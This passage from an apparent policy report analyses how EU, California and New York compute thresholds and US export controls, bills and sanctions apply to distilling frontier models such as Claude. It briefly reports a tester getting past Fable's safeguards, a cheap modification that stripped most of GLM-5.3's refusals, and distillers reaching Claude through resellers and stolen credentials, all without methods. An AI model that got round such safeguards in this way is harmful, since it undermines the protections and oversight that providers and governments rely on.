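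The teacher matters more for the 10²⁵ threshold, which uses "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission has detailed rules on what this includes:

- If the training text came from a model and isn't publicly accessible, the provider counts the computation that generated it. This includes rejected answers, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts all 100.
- If the text is publicly accessible, the provider doesn't count the computation that generated it.
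- If the new model starts from existing weights, the provider counts the compute that went into those weights.
- The provider doesn't count the compute that went into training a teacher model, or a reward model for RL.

For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. Compute used to generate the training text therefore seems not to count.

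Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher is understandable, because otherwise every small model fine-tuned on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But the rule treats two ways of acquiring a large model's abilities very differently. A company that starts from the model's weights has to count all of that model's compute, while one that trains on its answers counts only the compute used to generate them.

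The compute used to generate the teacher's outputs is also hard to estimate when the teacher is closed. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each weight that the model uses, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. A distiller would have to guess it, although the Commission expects compute estimates to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

Even a very large distillation campaign would probably add little compute. If exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, those Anthropic counted for Alibaba came to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. If Claude used 100 billion weights for each token, which is only a guess, generating that text would have taken between 3 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations, or at most 8 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

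### California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number and had a separate rule for models trained mainly on biological data.

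The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ on RL has therefore made a frontier model. This rule is sensible because a limit on pretraining alone would miss RL, which is now a large and growing part of the work.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. The computing power used to "train" a model might include the power used to generate its training text, but SB 53 doesn't settle this, whereas the EU guidelines do. The size of the teacher model doesn't count towards the student model's total computing power.

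Every "frontier developer" has to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A developer that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

The definition of a frontier developer seems to leave a gap for companies that build on each other's weights. It covers a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ test. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The resulting model is over the threshold, but on the most natural reading neither company is its frontier developer. The first never trained a model that large, and the second used only a fifth of the required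 compute. A regulator could argue that the first company's compute counts toward the second's total, since the test for a frontier model includes the original training run, but then anyone who briefly fine-tuned a published frontier model would be a frontier developer.

For the same reason, Cursor's 75 per cent share of the compute doesn't make it a frontier developer under California law, because the definition depends on the actual number of operations.

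SB 53 also treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. This provision wouldn't cover distillation, which learns from a model's outputs and doesn't require access to its weights. But the legislature recognised in the law, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day "pose significant catastrophic risk" and require more legislation.

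### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model counted as a frontier model under that version if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. A model also counted if its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" and the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

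The second route would have set a much lower threshold for distilled models. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at the speed and 50 per cent utilisation that the European Commission uses in its examples, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

However, the main duties applied to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute in total and more than $5 million on a single frontier model. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling Claude would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause therefore mainly affected big companies that released smaller models alongside their largest ones.

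Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by another law firm, explains that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds and adopted California's definition almost word for word. New York also adopted the $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither version of the definition has been in force.

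The amendment was meant to bring New York's law closer to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes concern about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationally, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* makes much the same point. New York seems to have dropped the clause on distilled models because California's law didn't have one. Neither article presents the change as a judgement that distilled models are safe.

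New York's law still differs from California's in some respects. Large frontier developers must file a statement about their ownership, and most critical incidents must be reported within 72 hours. Cooley also notes that a new state office can write detailed rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask companies about distillation, but a rule extending the law to smaller distilled models would be hard to reconcile with the definition the legislature chose.

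### One small student under the three laws

Take a student with 8 billion weights, which a developer fine-tunes on 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. For ordinary language models, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. One pass through the data takes 6 × 8 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly 500,000 times below 10²⁶. Three passes would take three times as much, which makes no difference to any of the results.

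Suppose the developer started from another company's model, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the same formula, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The EU and California both include the original run when they measure the finished model, so the student's figures in those rows of the table are much larger than the figure for its distillation run alone.

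| Rule | Threshold | What counts | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, becoming a provider by modifying a model | 2.4 × 10²³ | The distillation run | About 1,250 times |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The original training and the distillation run | About 14 times |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | The original training and the distillation run | About 140 times |
| New York (2025), distilled frontier model | $5 million | The cost of the distillation run | About 23,000 times |
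| New York (from 2027), frontier model | 10²⁶ | The original training and the distillation run | About 140 times |

On the assumptions above, the distillation run would take about 108 hours on one H100 and cost about $216. The teacher's text would cost $60,000, for 4 billion tokens at $15 per million. New York law doesn't count the cost of that text, but even if it did, the total would be far below $5 million.

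Generating the text may also take more computation than training the student on it. If the teacher were DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, writing 4 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the developer kept only one answer in four, generating all the answers would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, six times as many as training the student. Even with this added to the EU's total, the student would be at about one-fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

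So the developer has no duties as a frontier developer in California or New York, and by the EU's indicator it isn't the provider of the modified model. The company that made the base model remains the provider in the EU, unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. In that case, a developer that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider.

The developer would need about a billion samples, instead of 800,000, to cross the one-third line. But compute is a poor guide to how much a small amount of carefully chosen data can change a model. Training on only 1,000 samples raised s1's AIME score by 23 points, and the modification that removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals cost an estimated $4,400.

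### What "knowledge distillation" would have covered

New York's deleted definition of distillation is still worth testing because other legislators may copy it. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers clearly fits the definition. RL with a larger model as grader probably doesn't, because researchers normally contrast RL with supervised learning. Suppose Claude marks a student model's answers as good or bad. If the developer fine-tunes the student on the good ones, the technique is supervised and uses a larger model's output. If the developer instead uses RL, with a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, the training probably isn't covered, which is odd because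 the gradient can have the same form.

On-policy distillation is harder to classify because it runs as RL, but the teacher's signal for every token works much like a label in supervised learning. Under New York's law, using the larger model in any way was enough, so it didn't matter whether token probabilities were "outputs". But a court could reasonably have decided either way on whether the method was "supervised".

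The definition clearly didn't cover distillation from a teacher of equal size, as when Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B to repair a fine-tuned copy. The omission may have been deliberate, because a company that repairs its own model isn't acquiring anyone else's abilities. But it also left out cases where a developer distils a competitor's model into one of the same size.

Even "larger" is ambiguous, because a teacher can have more weights than its student but use fewer for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, while its student R1-Distill-Llama-70B has 70 billion and uses them all. If the teacher is closed, the student's developer may not know either figure for the teacher, or whether its training cost enough to make it a frontier model.

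The requirement of similar capabilities is probably the most difficult part. The definition doesn't say which capabilities count or how similar they must be. R1's 32-billion-weight student came close to R1 in maths but was well behind in science. The definition also depends on the result, so the law would not have covered a company that trained in exactly the same way but ended up with too weak a model.

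A better definition would cover training on another model's outputs, probabilities or scores, regardless of the method or the sizes of the two models. It would also cover a huge number of harmless small models, so it would need a separate test to decide which ones matter.

### Compute thresholds and capability tests

The best argument for using compute as that test is that developers know it in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Under the EU rules, a company that plans to exceed 10²⁵ operations has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. A threshold also spares thousands of smaller developers from testing every model they make.

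*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Distillation makes that compromise worse. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warned that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models improve. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), pretraining compute was an early basis for regulation, but RL and computation at inference have since become relatively more important. California and New York count RL toward their compute thresholds, but no existing regime attaches duties to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). That paper still considers training thresholds useful for initial screening.

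Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models will eventually cover models well behind them. The paper also points out that regulators depend on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

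Judging a model by what it can do would avoid some of these problems. A small student model that could give expert help with a biological weapon would be equally dangerous whether it had learned this from a teacher, from RL or from pretraining. In principle, the AI Act already judges models this way. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and training with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. A provider above that threshold can argue that its model is too weak to qualify, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. A distilled model could therefore become subject to the stricter duties without anyone proving who its teacher was.

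Finding the right models to test is difficult. A developer that used far less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations may not expect to have made one of the most advanced models, and the Commission can't examine every fine-tuned model on the internet. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and further fine-tuning can make the results out of date.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed. It suggests comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average hides. For example, if two models each get 80 of 100 questions right but never fail on the same question, their scores are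 identical although they differ on 40 questions.

This would have caught the hypothetical company that turned V3 into R1. But such tests are slower and more expensive than estimating compute, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest looking for cheaper measures that predict the change, such as the amount of fine-tuning data. They don't propose a numerical threshold, and they think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to bound in advance how much fine-tuning could change a model.

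Regulators have so far kept using compute thresholds, with plans to revise them. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold or add benchmarks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended regular reviews and adjustments. The EU can now also enforce its rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

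Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set a spending threshold instead. It would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in total over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier to audit than computing operations, but a $100 million minimum would still miss nearly everyone who distils models cheaply.

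California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it. A compute threshold is simple and developers can predict whether they will cross it, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can test a released model's capabilities, but its developer can't be sure of them before training. New York's distillation clause would have done badly on all three criteria whenever the teacher model was closed, because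 neither the student's developer nor outsiders could easily have established how large the teacher was.

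## United States export controls on chips, weights and API access

The EU, California and New York regulate whoever develops a model, while the US federal government has mostly tried to control what foreign companies can get from American ones. The federal government has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, wrote a rule on model weights that it never enforced, and for almost three weeks in 2026 cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Export law deals mainly with things that somebody can send abroad, so it works better for chips than for a model's answers.

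### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for which destinations. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items covered by its regulations.

Chips fit this system easily because somebody has to ship them, and weights fit it because a company can copy the file to a computer abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration gave certain weights their own entry on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations also exempt widely published software, so they can do little to restrict open weights that anyone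 can already download.

With an API, the customer receives only text and the model stays on the provider's servers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that its regulations don't cover computing power that a company provides over a network, and repeated this in 2014. It took the same view of foreigners using software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the program or receive its code.

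On 2 June 2026 CNAS pointed out that if BIS put Moonshot on the Entity List, Nvidia would need a licence to ship it a chip, but an American AI company might not need one to answer queries that Moonshot could use for distillation. Listing Moonshot would still make American companies screen for it and would damage its reputation.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten days later, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export after all. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models at the time. The order applied even to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional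 safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models remained available elsewhere.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute, which was about Fable's safeguards rather than distillation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

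Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company about a new licence requirement. These letters take effect immediately and don't require public consultation. BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

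The legal basis was rather strained. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

### Whether an answer can be an export

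The letter covered sending the model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The second part relies on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American engineer showing a Brazilian colleague the source code of a controlled program can count as an export to Brazil.

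Someone who asks Fable a question never sees its code or weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Harvard essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an API answer as a release of the model.

The government's best reply might be to point to distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on enough of Claude's answers, then giving it access to Claude is arguably much like giving it the technology. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the rule on deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work out source code from it. It argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make Claude's answers a release of the technology.

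The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation can be quick. The s1 project needed only 1,000 reasoning traces and 26 minutes of training. But the student model's weights still differed from those of its teacher, Gemini, so it is hard to argue that Google had released Gemini.

Another theory is that some of a model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably include a model's output. Under that theory, detailed instructions for making a controlled chip could need a licence, but the solution to a competition maths problem probably wouldn't, so most of the text distillers want would remain uncontrolled. The June letter targeted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

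A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the order eight days later, so the lawsuit probably didn't produce a ruling on whether inference is an export. Anthropic had shut the models down within hours of the order. Even an AI company with a good legal argument may not want to risk penalties for violating export law while a court considers it.

The government also has less formal ways to control access. In June President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". If a developer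 delays a model at the government's request, nobody has to decide whether an API answer is an export, but customers and competitors can't tell what the rules are.

### The White House memorandum and the House bill

The White House's main statement on distillation is NSTM-4, a memorandum signed on 23 April 2026 by Michael Kratsios, head of its science office. It includes the accusation of industrial-scale campaigns that the Chinese embassy called slander. In it, the White House also promises to share information with American AI companies, help them defend themselves, and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum is a statement of policy and doesn't itself prohibit distillation.

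The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, Republicans from Michigan, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby (2026).

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* reproduces, the querying must also do at least one of these things:

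- get around technical, contractual or geographic controls on access
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to train or improve another model.

This is broader than New York's deleted definition of distillation because it doesn't depend on the training method or the size of the models. It would probably cover using Claude as a grader or to clean training data. But it refers to "querying", so a company that only bought saved conversations, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, could argue that it never queried Claude.

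Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and coordination of its requests, or from how closely their timing matches the development of another model. MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours could be such evidence. The inference could be wrong, since a large customer that tests every new model might switch just as quickly.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify distillers and the resellers who sell them access. It would then publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could freeze the property of companies the department identified and prohibit Americans from dealing with them.

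Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the government would also have to vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. The vote would cover only attacks identified after the first assessment, so if the State Department took its full 180 days for that assessment, officials would have only about a month of newly identified attacks to consider. Alibaba's alleged campaign of May to July 2026 could lead to sanctions under the bill, but it wouldn't require an Entity List vote.

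In June, Huizenga tried to attach the text to another bill, with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) kept the same definition and timetable. H.R. 8283 doesn't appear to have become law. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

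A second, more modest bill followed in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, help companies counter foreign distillation. This could be useful to smaller developers that don't have detection teams like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

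### Sanctions on distillers and resellers

The threat of sanctions became more specific in July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security.

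CNAS proposes to start by putting foreign resellers that carry distillation traffic on the Entity List. It would also have the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop American companies from providing inference to named Chinese developers. If the distillation continued, the government would also freeze those developers' assets.

Emergency powers in some ways fit inference better than export law does, because sanctions can cover services. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers law doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The company that sued over the June order also made that argument.

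Congress could instead give BIS clear authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. CNAS thinks the act would let BIS regulate inference through APIs. BIS might first have to put the models on its control list, because it has deleted the entry for weights.

Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude to Chinese developers, and they allegedly got access anyway, so it isn't clear how much a ban on serving them would add. A ban would make American companies more careful, but they can't refuse customers they don't recognise as Chinese developers. Measures against resellers seem more promising because several distillers may use the same reseller.

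Resellers are hard to stop, though. CNAS found that many of their servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore, and that one reseller lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. Microsoft sued a group in December 2024 for selling access with stolen credentials, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. A reseller can close and reopen under another name faster than the government can update a list.

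Sanctions on developers would also affect American companies. Entity listing restricts what Americans can send to Moonshot, so it wouldn't by itself stop Cursor from running the copy of Kimi it already has. Freezing Moonshot's property could make it illegal to pay for the separate commercial agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of some businesses. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of new models, which would hurt companies that build on them.

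### The November rule on remote access to chips

A BIS rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, which the regulations didn't clearly forbid. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

The rule still regulates hardware. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

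The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running without interruption, that many chips could supply in about eight days the 147,000 chip hours that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1.

That limit would hardly affect a company that only wanted to fine-tune a student on a teacher's answers. The small student in the previous section needed 108 hours on a single H100. But developers use tens of thousands of chips to pretrain large models and run RL on them, so losing rented computing power would affect that work much more. This may be why people close to Moonshot and Z.AI expect delays.

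The chip rule may also make distillation more attractive, because a developer that has Claude write training data uses Anthropic's computers instead of its own. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. If the United States restricts chips but not distillation, Chinese developers have a partial substitute for the chips, though they still need some to train on the text Claude writes.

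| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | In force | Exports to listed organisations, mainly hardware and software. Probably not inference |
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 1 July | Weights and inference, for two models |
| NSTM-4 | In force as policy | Nothing directly |
| H.R. 8283 | Approved in committee, apparently not law | Querying closed models without permission in order to train other models |
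| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January | Remote use of controlled technology, possibly including inference |
| Emergency order on distillation | Proposed by CNAS | Inference for named developers and resellers |
| November chip rule | In force | Hardware in data centres that serve certain foreign companies |

### What supporters and critics disagree about

Supporters' main argument is national security. CNAS notes that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and worries that stronger models would help Chinese hackers who have already broken into American infrastructure. Hansen thinks that slowing distillation would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. Both arguments depend on how much distillation helps, which is uncertain. Hansen's also depends on American companies spending the extra time on safety.

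The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which supports the bill in principle, adds that a distilled model may gain a leading model's abilities but lose its safeguards. Experiments have found that some safeguards transfer and others don't. The same risk exists when the teacher's owner allows the distillation. If lost safeguards are the main concern, testing the finished model would address it more directly than asking whether its developer had permission.

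The Center first criticizes the bill for relying too heavily on terms of service to define a "model extraction attack", because those terms differ a great deal between companies. SpaceXSI's business terms forbid training any AI system on Grok's output without special permission, so a French company that trained an email sorter on Grok's labels might have carried out an attack. It wouldn't have if it had used ChatGPT under OpenAI's May 2025 terms and kept the sorter for itself. An AI company could therefore change what counts as an attack by editing its terms.

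The French company could be covered because the bill's definition of an "entity of concern" extends beyond China and Russia to any foreign person who conducts such an attack. A university group in Zurich that repeated the s1 experiment in breach of a provider's terms could end up on the public list, while an American group that did the same could not. Officials probably wouldn't list the Swiss researchers, but a law about industrial-scale campaigns shouldn't depend on officials' discretion to leave them out. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation is better because it applies only to extraction at scale for foreign adversaries.

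Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that it is ordinary competition when customers prefer a free model to an expensive one. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models should still have to meet rules on reducing risk.

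Export controls are also a strange tool for keeping Chinese models out, since an American who downloads Kimi is importing it. An existing executive order on foreign communications technology covers imports, but using it wouldn't remove the copies that American companies already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work if they are applied before a developer loses control of the weights by publishing them.

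Other critics doubt that denying access works for long. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, points out that controls on software and data have historically worked much less well than controls on physical goods. Another Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy that denying rivals the best models keeps the United States ahead. These criticisms apply more strongly to controls on inference than to controls on chips, which are expensive to make and much harder to copy. They also don't rule out a policy that aims only to delay competitors by a few months.

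Sharing information is probably the least controversial measure. A distiller can spread its requests among several AI and cloud companies, so each may see only part of a campaign. American companies already exchange some warnings, but CNAS says uncertainty about competition law and a federal law on the privacy of stored communications limits what they share. CNAS recommends official guidance that would let them share signs of suspicious accounts without sharing what customers wrote. H.R. 8283 would also create a confidential channel to the Commerce Department.

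### What would show that the controls work

A fall in detected distillation requests wouldn't be enough to show that enforcement is working, because distillers may have become better at hiding. The price that resellers charge Chinese customers for Claude would be a useful second measure, since it should rise relative to Anthropic's own price if enforcement makes access harder. CNAS recommends studying resellers' prices and locations, along with what Chinese engineers say about their reliance on distillation.

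The government also needs to know whether less access leads to weaker models. CNAS suggests controlled experiments, which could give a rough guide even if the results don't carry over perfectly to the largest training runs. American companies could run these experiments well because they have the teacher models, but they would have to publish their methods and scores in more detail than Anthropic has so far.

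The hardest part will be separating the effects of the different measures. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protections in the same autumn that the chip rule took effect, and Z.AI's delay may be due to both. The pattern of the slowdown could help distinguish them. Lambert thinks Claude is especially useful as a teacher for long tasks with software tools, so if distillation mattered a lot, Chinese models should fall behind on those tasks first, particularly models from the companies that sent Claude the most requests. If they fell behind equally in maths, where programs can check the answers and RL needs no teacher, the chip shortage would be the more likely cause.
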